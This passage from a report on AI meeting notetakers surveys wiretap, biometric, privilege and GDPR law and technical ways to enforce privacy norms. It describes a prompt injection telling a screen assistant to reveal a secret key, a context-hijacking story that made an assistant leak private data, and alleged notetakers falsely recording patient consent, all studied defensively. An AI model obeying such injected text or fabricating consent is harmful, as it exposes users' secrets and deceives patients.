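Granola is probably in a weaker position than Otter on consent, because nobody else on a call can see it. The complaint in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, which began on 30 July 2026, quotes the company's marketing: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to notify people of the transcription, but both are off by default. Barnes & Thornburg note that a win for Otter might not protect Granola, because a court could distinguish the two on visibility alone.

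The complaint also alleges that Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models on some plans unless the customer opts out. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) points out that participants without an account can't opt out. Even a customer may opt out too late, because Granola says it can't extract data from a model after training.

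*Thele v. Google* shows why people who suspect that an assistant has read their messages may struggle to get a case heard. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, letting its AI analyse private communications. In July 2026, the court dismissed the case for lack of standing. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed, so they had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue. The court also found that they couldn't seek an order against the features because they could switch the features off. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* notes that the plaintiffs had permission to amend their complaint, and they have since done so.

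The Otter plaintiffs could plead injury more easily because they alleged that Otter had recorded their own conversations. A person whose colleague uses an unseen notetaker may not know what it captured, so injury may be harder to plead when the capture is less visible. The point about switching features off wouldn't apply to that person, since Ana can't change the settings on Ben's laptop.

More suits have followed, including a September 2026 complaint that accuses Zoom's AI Companion of collecting voiceprints without consent (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*). Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports a user's claim that his smart glasses recorded him without hearing their trigger words. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) covers a Pennsylvania case from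 November. Two earlier California suits over AI notes of medical visits allege that the notes falsely stated that patients had consented to the recording. If so, the assistant fabricated evidence of consent. No court appears to have decided yet whether any of these products broke the law.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. ZwillGen summarises the requirements as notice, a written release and a retention policy. The written release is a stricter form of consent than informal agreement at the start of a meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reports that Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter on behalf of everyone whose voiceprint it had collected in Illinois over five years.

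A company may need a release even if it never tries to identify anyone. In a case against Meta, a federal judge held that what mattered was whether the company could use voice data to identify the plaintiff, not whether it had done so. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that the ruling could affect meeting transcription. The risk is greatest for single-microphone devices, which have to tell voices apart.

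If an assistant keeps voiceprints of people who refuse consent so that it can recognise them later, it may need a written release from them too. BIPA wouldn't help Ana much, because it protects measurements of her voice rather than what she said about her leave.

### Records in court

A lawful recording can still harm the people in it if a court orders its disclosure. In the United States, attorney-client privilege normally keeps confidential legal advice from the other side, but sharing the advice with outsiders can end that protection. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers. ABC News reported that the judge did so because the defendant had already shared the material with a third party, Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

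An AI notetaker in a meeting with a lawyer also sends the conversation to an outside company, so a court might apply the same reasoning. But it might not, because a law firm that approves a notetaker under a strict confidentiality contract is in a different position from a defendant who uses a chatbot, and law firms already rely on outside companies for email and storage. One trial judge's order also doesn't bind other courts.

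Given this uncertainty, it is sensible to keep notetakers out of privileged meetings unless a lawyer has approved the tool and its contract. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing notetakers before meetings start. Automatic sharing also creates risk. If a company's lawyer had stayed on the line with Bilzerian's investors, the transcript Bilzerian received would have contained legal advice, and the firm might have had to persuade a court that an accidental email should not end the privilege.

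Privilege resembles contextual integrity more closely than wiretap law does, because privilege depends on people's roles, the purpose of the conversation and whether it was confidential. But when privileged information reaches the wrong recipient, the client is often the one harmed, because they may lose the protection.

### European rules on purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both the capture of a recording and what happens to it afterwards. The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 5 also requires them to limit the data to what is needed for those purposes and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

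An employer also needs a legal basis for recording. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers consent problematic at work because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer would more often rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people recorded. Health information, such as Ana's request for leave, needs an additional justification under Article 9.

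Suppose Ana's employer tells staff that it records project meetings to produce minutes, but the assistant later uses Ana's remark to answer the manager's question about extra testing. Under Article 6, the employer would have to consider how the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for Ana, and any safeguards. These factors closely resemble those in a CI analysis. The employer would probably have trouble justifying an answer that gave the medical reason for Ana's absence.

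The GDPR is less precise about sharing between colleagues. It places most duties on the organisation, so an email from one employee to another is not automatically a disclosure to an outsider. Whether Dev or the manager should see a passage depends on general principles of necessity and security, which a busy team may find hard to apply. The regulation also exempts purely personal or household activity, so a guest who records a dinner for private use may fall outside it, but the company that processes the recording is still covered.

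### The project meeting under law and contextual integrity

The table below shows these differences for the same set of events. Its legal columns cover only wiretap and recording law and assume that the vendor does not use the conversation for its own purposes.

| Event | US federal law | California law | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben secretly records the meeting for his own notes | Lawful, since Ben consents | Probably unlawful | Prima facie violation |
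| All four accept a notetaker at the start, and it records Ana's remark | Lawful | Probably lawful | Prima facie violation, if she spoke in confidence |
| The notetaker emails the remark to the manager | Lawful | Probably lawful | Leak |
| Ben repeats the remark to the manager from memory | Lawful | Lawful | Leak |
| Ana secretly records the manager's threat about her promotion | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Prima facie violation, perhaps justified |

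The third row is the worst for Ana because both laws would probably permit the email that harmed her. The Wiretap Act's main restrictions on disclosure and use apply only to information obtained through an unlawful interception. Section 631's ban on using information similarly depends on a violation during capture. If the capture was lawful, these statutes barely limit which colleagues may later read which passages. Employment laws or other privacy laws might limit this. Ana could also argue that she never agreed to have her private remarks recorded, but she did accept the notetaker.

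*Ribas* is also another example of how the law can leave the speaker unprotected. The former husband sued under a California rule against disclosing other people's telephone messages, too. That claim failed because the rule required permission only from the recipient, his former wife, and she had given it. Under CI, the recipient's consent alone isn't enough to permit sharing information given in confidence.

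The newer cases do pay more attention to recipients. A woman suing the voice company SoundHound was told, when she phoned a Chipotle restaurant, that the call would be recorded. She argues that she was not told an AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. Similarly, the Otter ruling depends on what the vendor did with the conversations. But these arguments concern the company behind the software, and they would not protect Ana from a notetaker that never trains on her words but emails them to her manager.

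The law is this narrow for good reasons. People can go to prison for violating a wiretap statute, so they need to know in advance what it forbids. It is fairly clear whether everyone agreed to a recording, but Ben and Ana might honestly disagree about whether she spoke in confidence. A court that had to judge every passage by its social norms would be slow and hard to predict.

The last row of the table shows the strongest objection to requiring everyone's consent. Ana may need a recording to prove what the manager said, and an all-party rule lets the manager veto it. A one-party rule lets her make the recording, but it also lets the manager secretly record her. Either rule applies equally to both, although only the manager decides on promotions.

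## Norms written as fixed rules

Recording law would probably let a notetaker email Ana's remark to her manager. Her employer could still prevent this by writing a norm in advance and having software apply it the same way every time. CONCORD's hard lock on bank credentials works like this. All-party consent statutes are fixed rules too, though courts enforce them after the event. The hard part is turning a loosely understood norm, such as "don't pass on what colleagues tell you in confidence", into conditions a computer can check.

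### From a norm to a formula

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, expresses part of her theory in logic. In its model, people act in roles, such as patient or doctor, and send each other messages. A message contains attributes, which are types of information about a particular subject, such as Ana's health. Each message adds to what the recipient knows, and roles can change over time. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) explains that norms divide the possible histories of such a system into those that respect privacy and those that don't.

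A positive norm allows a flow if a condition holds. For example, the US health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm allows a flow only if a condition holds. Under HIPAA, a hospital may disclose psychotherapy notes only if the patient authorises it, with a few exceptions. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the positive norms and N₁, N₂ and so on the negative ones, then

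allowed = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …).

A flow therefore needs one positive norm in its favour, and a single negative norm can block it.

*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) uses this structure to write out the disclosure requirements of HIPAA and of GLBA, a US law on financial privacy. With explanations, they take up about 120 pages. HIPAA consists mostly of positive norms, so it forbids any disclosure it doesn't list, whereas GLBA has only negative norms and allows any disclosure it doesn't forbid. An organisation that writes rules for an ambient assistant has to make the same choice, which determines whether flows that nobody anticipated are allowed.

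Norms can also depend on the order of events, which temporal logic expresses with operators such as "at some time in the past" and "since". Under GLBA, a bank may share certain customer data with an outside company only if it gave the customer a chance to object beforehand and the customer has not objected since. Other conditions concern the future. If a hospital can't ask a patient in a coma about appearing in its directory, it must offer the choice once it is practical to do so. Software can't check at the time of disclosure whether the hospital will later offer that choice.

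*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that temporal logic might not be able to model real-life norms, because formalising some of them leads to paradox. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replies that the paradox comes from poorly translating "permitted" as "will happen eventually". The formula above avoids that mistake, because under it an assistant may have permission to send a summary and never send it.

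### Two rules for the project meeting

Ana's employer might start with two negative norms. The first is that no passage goes to anyone who was absent when somebody said it. If send(r, x) means that the assistant sends passage x to person r, the rule is

Always: send(r, x) → Once(spoken(x) ∧ present(r)).

The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and Once means "at some time in the past". So the assistant may send someone a passage only if that person was present at some earlier time when somebody was saying it.

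The second rule is that health information goes to nobody else without the agreement of its subject, q:

Always: (send(r, x) ∧ health(x, q) ∧ r ≠ q) → (¬withdrew(q, r, x) Since agreed(q, r, x)).

The symbol ¬ means "not". The right-hand side holds if q agreed to let r have the passage and has not withdrawn that agreement since. The condition r ≠ q lets the assistant send Ana her own remarks.

The employer also needs a positive norm, such as permission to send notes to anyone on the invitation. Together, the three rules give these results:

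| Flow | On the invitation? | Present at the time? | Health rule satisfied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's leave, to the manager | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Ana's leave, to Ben | Yes | Yes | No, unless Ana agrees | Blocked |
| New deadline, to Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| New deadline, to Dev | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |

Either negative norm would have stopped the email to the manager. The health rule also keeps Ana's remark out of Ben's copy, which seems right, because telling him in person didn't mean she agreed to a written record.

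An assistant can apply a rule about past events only if it has recorded them. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), which describes a system for preventing data leaks, requires developers to store any history a rule depends on. Here, the assistant would have to store who was present for each passage, which typical memory software doesn't do. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that if a record lacks a field a rule needs, nobody can determine afterwards whether the assistant complied.

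### Blocking types of content

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) presents a filter for assistants that watch a shared screen. It controls what the assistant may observe, retain and say. In the paper's example, a screen shows a support ticket number, a secret access key and an instruction to the assistant to reveal the key. Before the model receives anything, the filter lets the ticket number through and replaces the key and the instruction with placeholders. A second control keeps the key out of memory, and a third holds back any reply that contains it.

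The prototype doesn't yet capture live screens or sound, and it lacks the planned consent controls. To test the filter on realistic input, Negi and Beshane rendered 480 invented technical support screens and used software to read the text from the images. The filter removed 889 (92%) of the 968 secrets and personal details that were still readable. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, removed 58%.

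The filter removed 97% of the sensitive items on three types of screen that had not been used to write its rules, but it also removed 24% of the words that the assistant needed for its task. For example, it deleted the label "payments-db" all 50 times, because the word "secret" in front of it made it look like a password. If an engineer had asked for help with that item, the assistant would not have had the label.

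The filter is much weaker on information without a fixed format. It removed only 49% of people's names, compared with 73% for Presidio. Most private speech also lacks the kind of recognisable pattern that a card number has, since someone can mention an illness in countless ways. Negi and Beshane also acknowledge that content types only approximate contextual integrity, because the filter doesn't consider who is involved or on what terms. It would treat Ana's remark the same way in Ben's private notes as in an email to the manager.

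### Giving the model only what the task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits an assistant into two language models. The user states a task, such as booking a restaurant table. One model looks through all the user's data and selects what the task requires, perhaps a name and phone number. The other talks to the restaurant and has access only to that selection. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the assistant has to ask the user.

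This design protects against context hijacking, in which an outsider invents a situation that seems to justify sharing more. In one example, the outsider describes an alien invasion and asks for the user's data to save the Earth. When an ordinary assistant running on Google's Gemini Ultra received a single message of this kind, the share of private data it protected fell from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97%, because the outsider's story never reached the model that selected the data.

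Only the separation between the models is a fixed rule. The first model still has to judge what the task needs, and any mistake it makes passes to the second. Bagdasarian and colleagues chose this approach because they thought a table of permitted data for every situation couldn't cover new tasks or unstructured material such as emails. They tested it on invented profiles written as neat lists, with one question from the outsider, so a meeting transcript would probably be harder to divide. Limiting data to what the task needs also wouldn't protect Ana when the manager asks about testing in March, because her leave is relevant to the answer.

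### Rules for whole meetings

An organisation can also write rules that don't require software to understand speech. Much of the legal advice on notetakers amounts to a list of meetings where they should be banned, such as dismissals and conversations with lawyers. Another possible rule would let an assistant record only if the host started the recording and has stayed in the meeting.

Such rules would probably have prevented only some of the known errors. A ban on recording dismissals would have prevented the transcript that Waninger received. The host rule probably would not have prevented it, because the company's representatives stayed on the call, as Bilzerian's investors did on theirs. The host rule would have prohibited the Ontario recording, but the hospital had no control over the former physician's software, so the hospital would still have needed the virtual lobby that the commissioner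 recommended.

None of this would help Ana, because a ban is unlikely to cover a project meeting, and the calendar entry didn't change when the conversation became personal. A calendar entry can also be misleading from the start if a manager lists a dismissal as a "catch-up". Negi and Beshane describe a similar limit in Zoom's AI Companion, whose privacy settings apply to a whole session and don't control what the assistant may observe during it.

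### The case for fixed rules

People can inspect a fixed rule before anyone relies on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Open Policy Agent, a tool that keeps rules separate from the software they govern, so that staff can test each new version of the rules. A system that applies such rules can also log the reasons for every refusal. Ana could read the two rules above and work out what would happen to her remark, but nobody can reliably predict a language model's judgement in this way.

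Writing a norm precisely can also expose its gaps. DeYoung and colleagues found one in GLBA, which restricts what an outside company may do with customer data it receives from a bank. If that company passes the data to a second company, the restriction no longer applies, because the second company did not receive the data from a bank. They suggest that the restriction cover all data that originated at a bank, however many companies it has passed through. The absent-person rule has the same gap. It covers only what the meeting's assistant sends, so Ben's own assistant could forward his copy to Dev.

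Fixed rules also give consistent answers, and persuasive requests don't change them. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between a language model and the records of a simulated clinic. The gate checks whether a person's role permits access to a document and, for a record about an individual, whether the person is assigned to that individual. A doctor can therefore open only their own patients' charts. The gate doesn't use the wording of a request, so a made-up story can't change its decision. Its decisions matched the written policy for all 2,520 combinations of 24 people and 105 documents. Software that applies a policy correctly should score 100%, so this result mostly confirms that the rules were programmed without mistakes.

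The last advantage is that somebody is responsible for the rule. In the original project meeting, it was unclear whom Ana should complain to. With a written policy, she could find out which rule let the email through and who approved it, and that person could correct it. But her manager might have approved it, and a bad rule causes the same mistake every time. Thornton and colleagues treat whether a policy is good as a separate question from whether the gate enforces it.

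### Who supplies the facts

A gate can apply its rules perfectly and still leak if its information is wrong. Thornton and colleagues tested this by having language models label the clinic's documents instead of a person. Each model gave each document a sensitivity level and a list of roles that could see it. Under the original policy, the gate should have allowed 259 of the 2,520 combinations and refused the other 2,261.

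| Model | Sensitivity level correct | List of roles correct | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 |

With GPT-5.4, the gate allowed the fewest improper flows but refused 39% of the legitimate ones. Repeating the labelling also changed the results. In each of five runs with identical instructions, Opus 4.8 wrongly allowed between 34 and 57 flows, and a majority vote across the runs barely helped.

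The researchers conclude that a model can describe what a document contains, but an accountable person should decide who may see it. The first part of the experiment supports this less strongly than it seems. It used one set of human labels as the answer key, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, and it gave the models only general guidance on the clinic's policy. A model with the full policy would probably do better, but people would already have written most of the rules. The variation between runs is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the answer key.

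The two meeting rules don't require anyone to list permitted roles, but applying them requires knowing who was present and what counts as health information. A video call's participant list is a fairly good record of who was present, unless two people share a laptop, but a wristband has no such list. Health information can also be harder to recognise than Ana's "medical leave". For example, "I'm at the clinic on Tuesdays" could be about treatment or about a customer. If the software classifies it as business, the health rule won't block it.

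People don't always agree on such questions either. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people mark what to remove from a set of documents. Their choices matched the researchers' labels for 89% of information classed as sensitive everywhere, such as access keys, but for only 48% of information whose sensitivity depends on context. Fixed rules are therefore best suited to information that is sensitive everywhere.

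Lawmakers face the same difficulty. DeYoung and colleagues found that all but one of the clauses they formalised depend on the type of information in a message, and they left people to judge that type. Many clauses also depend on purposes or beliefs, such as a hospital's suspicion that a death resulted from a crime. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that software could enforce 47 of 84 HIPAA clauses and 12 of 15 GLBA clauses with little or no auditing of individual disclosures. For the other clauses, Datta and colleagues developed a program that checks what it can from the logs and leaves the rest to human auditors. Auditing works for holding a hospital to account, but it would find Ana's leak only after the manager had read the email.

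### Exceptions and new practices

The health rule would be too strict in a hospital. At the Ontario liver rounds, physicians needed to discuss patients with colleagues, and HIPAA allows disclosure for treatment without the patient's consent. The rule would need an exception for treatment, another for emergencies and perhaps a third for staff who administer medical leave. DeYoung and colleagues count 19 exceptions to 65 norms in HIPAA, and 10 exceptions to five norms in GLBA.

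Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018) gives an example in Legalease, a language for privacy rules with which Microsoft checked Bing's advertising software. The policy bans the use of internet addresses for advertising, except in shortened form. It allows their use for detecting abuse, except in combination with account information. Engineers can make such a policy work by labelling databases and programs, but in ordinary conversation the assistant has to recognise something else for every exception, such as whether a remark describes an emergency.

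Rules also fall behind new practices. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* calls a flow that no existing norm covers a "lacuna". Suppose that Ben's wristband reports a shift in his relationship with Ana. The plain-language version of the absent-person rule doesn't apply, because nobody said this aloud. But the formula requires that somebody said the passage while the recipient was present, so it would block the report from everyone, including Ben. The two versions give the same result for everything people say in the meeting, but different results once the assistant starts to draw inferences.

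Even settled norms can change. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* raises the question of how a classroom discussion board with built-in privacy norms should adapt when online courses change how people teach. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, say that programmable rules often don't match users' shifting expectations. It may also be unclear what the programmer should write down. According to CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019), Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Michael Tschantz found the theory's notion of a norm hard to define precisely.

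However, slow change can be an advantage. Even if notetakers become so common that people expect them, a written rule stays the same until somebody decides to change it, and Ana can object to that decision.

### When blocking too much is acceptable

Suppose that at minute 45, Ben realises that the software Dev is due to release that night will delete customer records. Dev has already left, so the absent-person rule keeps the warning out of his summary. An exception for decisions wouldn't help, because nobody has decided anything yet. The employer could drop the rule and rely on a list of approved recipients instead. However, as *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out, such a control can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved recipient but not from telling an approved one too much.

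Defenders of fixed rules can accept some bad results if the rules cover only a few severe harms. By the earlier comparison of errors, if a share p of the flows in a category would be leaks, blocking them all is better than allowing them all when the harm of a leak (H) and the loss from blocking a useful flow (B) satisfy

H/B > (1 − p)/p.

If 2% of the passages that an assistant might send to absent people would be leaks, the absent-person rule is justified only if a leak is more than 49 times as bad as a lost passage. If 20% of the health information would be leaks, the health rule is justified if a leak is more than four times as bad. With a leak 20 times as bad, as in the earlier illustration, the employer should keep the health rule and drop the absent-person rule. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a narrow rule is easier to defend. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP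 Systems* has a category for the narrowest rules, "blocking norms", which cover flows that an organisation wants to stop by all means. Passwords and bank details are good candidates because leaking them is harmful and they are fairly easy to recognise.

Blocking a passage also does less harm if people can pass it on themselves. Ben, Ana and Chloe all heard the warning, and any of them could phone Dev, whereas nobody can make the manager forget about Ana's leave. But they have to know that the assistant withheld something. A notice to the manager could reveal that Ana had something to hide, so the assistant should notify only the people who were present. Ben would then know to call Dev before the release.

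## Norms learned from people's judgements and examples

Ben would have known from years of working with other people, rather than from a rule, that he should warn Dev about the faulty release and not tell the manager about Ana's leave. A model might learn such norms from surveys, examples or users' corrections, and then apply them to remarks that no rule-writer had thought of. The norms it learns depend on whose judgements it learns from.

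### Surveys

Researchers usually measure privacy norms with vignettes, which are short descriptions of an information flow that people rate. One for the project meeting might read: "An AI notetaker sends a colleague's request for medical leave to the colleague's manager, if the colleague has agreed. How acceptable is this?" The researchers then change only one parameter, for example by replacing the manager with a teammate or removing the agreement. The change in the average rating shows how much that parameter matters.

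The number of possible vignettes grows quickly. Three senders, five recipients, three subjects, six information types and four transmission principles would produce 3 × 5 × 3 × 6 × 4 = 1,080 vignettes. Researchers therefore hold some parameters fixed and show each person a random selection.

*Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) measured how acceptable people find different flows of data from voice assistants such as Alexa. The sender was always the assistant, and the data was always about the person speaking to it. The study varied the type of data (15 types, from weather requests to bank details), the recipient, and the conditions, such as a stated purpose or the right to delete the data. Each of the 120 scenarios listed several recipients or conditions to rate from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). The 1,738 participants,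 about half of whom used a voice assistant, each answered 24 scenarios.

The recipient affected the ratings most. When the recipient was another person, the type of data came next, but for companies and agencies the conditions mattered more than the type of data. To find general norms, Abdi and colleagues looked for features that led people to the same verdict roughly two-thirds of the time or more. The main ones were:

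| Flow | Verdict | Ratings that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything to a partner | Acceptable | 71% |
| Anything to close friends, with no stated purpose | Unacceptable | 69% |
| Anything to neighbours or visitors | Unacceptable | 88% |
| Voice recordings to other people | Unacceptable | 78% |
| Bank details to other people | Unacceptable | 87% |
| Anything to an app that doesn't need it | Unacceptable | 80% |
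| Anything to advertisers | Unacceptable | 86% |

Abdi and colleagues propose such norms as default settings, but the norms can conflict. Sharing bank details with a partner is acceptable under one norm and unacceptable under another, and the list doesn't specify which takes priority. The researchers also built a statistical model to predict whether a person would accept a particular flow. It was correct about 73% of the time, which they considered too inaccurate for deciding individual cases.

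The survey also provides little evidence about bystanders. Each vignette concerned the participant's own information, and the researchers did not study people who merely come within range of a device. Nobody rated a flow like the one that harmed Ana, in which a device someone else had switched on reported her words to a third person.

Norms for one kind of assistant may not carry over to another. Taheri and colleagues cite a vignette study of 300 ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected ratings more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. An employer who wanted to know the norms for notetakers would probably need a new survey.

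### The model's own judgement

A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, so its training may already cover many norms. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, tested this at Google with assistants that fill in web forms, such as an application for a bank account. Forms make scoring simple, because the assistant either fills in a field or leaves it blank. Utility was the share of necessary fields that the assistant filled in correctly. Leakage was the share of fields it should have left blank that it filled in, correctly or not.

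They compared four designs. In the simplest, one model filled in the form and decided what to leave out. In the others, a supervisor model judged each field, and the model that filled in the form never received the fields the supervisor rejected. One supervisor only answered yes or no, and another explained its reasoning first. The third wrote an "information flow card" setting out the CI parameters and the relevant norms before deciding. The cards gave the best results on both privacy and utility, which suggests that models have learned norms they don't apply unless prompted.

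Form-filling is easier than summarising a meeting. The assistant had 51 labelled items about one invented person, so it never had to work out whose information it was handling or who had heard it.

CI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by an overlapping group of researchers, covers more than forms. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails in eight domains, with human ratings that the developers did not release.

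Later benchmarks, including several described earlier, test agents that write messages, use tools or draw on long memories. Of these, researchers have used PrivacyLens (Shao and colleagues, 2024) most to measure the effects of training. PrivacyLens takes norms from privacy laws, research papers and crowd workers, and turns each into a story and then a record of an agent at work in someone's email or calendar. The model being tested writes the final message. One score is the share of messages that leak private information. Another, the adjusted leakage rate, counts leaks only among helpful messages, so that a model can't do well by refusing to write anything useful.

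Benchmarks with fixed records may still underestimate privacy risks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports substantially higher risks in live environments than in the static privacy tests they were built from.

### Training on examples

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to apply norms instead of only prompting them to. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), sets out the method. GPT-4 wrote the training data in three stages:

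1. The researchers combined a setting, a domain such as health care or work, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
2. GPT-4 expanded each combination into short scenarios that listed the information the task required and the information the principle restricted.
3. GPT-4 added names, details and conversation, and marked keywords for each required and restricted item.

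The model being trained had to reason about each item and then complete the task. If A is the number of required keywords, D the number of restricted ones, and a and d the numbers that appeared in its answer, the reward was

R = a/A − d/D,

or −1 if the answer ignored the required format. For each task, the model wrote several answers, and the training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

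Suppose the manager's summary should include the new deadline and Ben's tasks, but not Ana's leave or Ben's job application. A summary with both required items and neither restricted one scores 1. A summary with all four scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does an empty one. The reward therefore gives no advantage to sharing everything or sharing nothing, the two habits that privacy prompts encouraged in the CIMemories study, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). But because the reward only matches words, "Ana will be away to recover" would not lower the score if the keyword were "medical leave".

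These are the adjusted leakage rates on PrivacyLens:

| Model | Before | Told to reason about CI | After training | Helpfulness (0–3), before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% | 1.78, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% | 1.99, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 31.5% | 29.4% | 1.05, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% | 2.37, 2.30 |

Training reduced leaks more than prompting did and barely changed helpfulness. This is a good result for only 590 training examples, though about a third of the helpful messages still leaked information. The models also learned GPT-4's standard of what is appropriate. That standard evidently overlaps with the norms in PrivacyLens, which come partly from people and laws, because the models did better on that benchmark after training.

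*It Takes Two* (2026) found a smaller benefit from the same reward. In its comparison, the adjusted leakage rate of Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 49.4% to 43.2%. That experiment updated only a small set of added weights, so it doesn't refute the original result, but the gain may depend on the training method.

Its own method replaces the single score with two teachers. The model first explains why the task needs each required item and why each restricted item doesn't belong. One copy of the model then reads the reasons for sharing and another reads the reasons for withholding, and the model learns to write what both copies would find likely. For each possible next word, the target is

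p(word) ∝ p_share(word)^λ × p_withhold(word)^(1−λ),

where λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose that λ is ½, and that the sharing copy gives the name of an illness a probability of 0.64 while the withholding copy gives it 0.01. The illness gets a weight of √(0.64 × 0.01) = 0.08, less than a neutral word that both copies rate at 0.2. At λ = 0, models left out too much, and at λ = 1 they leaked, so somebody still has to decide how bad each error is.

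This cut the adjusted leakage rate of Qwen2.5 7B to 36.7%. The difference was larger on CIMemories, the test of long memories. After 48 tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the inappropriate facts without training, 21% after training with Lan and colleagues' reward, and under 5% with the two teachers. However, the method uses the same synthetic norms, so it makes the model better at following GPT-4's labels but doesn't improve the labels themselves.

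To learn norms from people, Tamber and colleagues had 599 annotators compare pairs of messages that AI agents had written in 1,350 invented scenarios. The annotators marked whether each message leaked something or left out something the task needed, then chose the better message and explained why. During training, the researchers gave a judge model the annotators' comments on the two original messages before it compared new attempts at the same task. They also penalised very short messages.

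The next table gives results on 200 held-out scenarios, with a privacy instruction in every case:

| Model | Leaks | Omits something needed | Neither error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, untrained | 52.9% | 53.2% | 21.6% |
| The same, with Lan and colleagues' reward | 29.3% | 66.3% | 22.8% |
| The same, with annotators' comments | 17.8% | 55.5% | 33.7% |

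With the annotators' comments, a small model that could run on an office computer leaked about as rarely as much larger models, but it still left out something necessary more than half the time. The keyword reward also reduced leaks, but mostly by making the model omit more. People should expect all these rates to be lower in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which current models had leaked.

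The annotators agreed moderately well about leaks (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all about omissions (0.12). The omissions figure is low partly because annotators rarely marked omissions, which lowers this statistic. They also couldn't see all of the agent's material, so they could notice a missing fact mainly when the other message included it.

### Corrections from users

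Abdi and colleagues suggest that an assistant start with general norms as defaults and learn each user's preferences over time, because few people will set detailed controls by hand. If Ben keeps deleting mentions of colleagues' health problems from draft summaries, the assistant could stop including them.

A single correction is ambiguous, though. Suppose Ben deletes Ana's leave from a summary for the manager. Each of the five parameters may or may not have mattered to him, so his deletion fits 2⁵ = 32 rules, from "send nothing to anyone" to "don't send exactly this". He might also have deleted the line because it was wrong or dull. The assistant could ask him why, but people tire of such questions. In the interviews by Taheri and colleagues, four of the eight participants who discussed a control for each remark didn't want one.

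Ben can correct only what he sees and cares about. Earlier, the rule was to keep a passage if its probability of being off-record, p, was below B/(B + H), where B is the loss from dropping on-record speech and H the harm from keeping off-record speech. Now suppose that people report a share u of the wrongly dropped remarks and a share b of the wrongly kept ones. An assistant that learns only from these reports will keep a passage if

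p < uB/(uB + bH).

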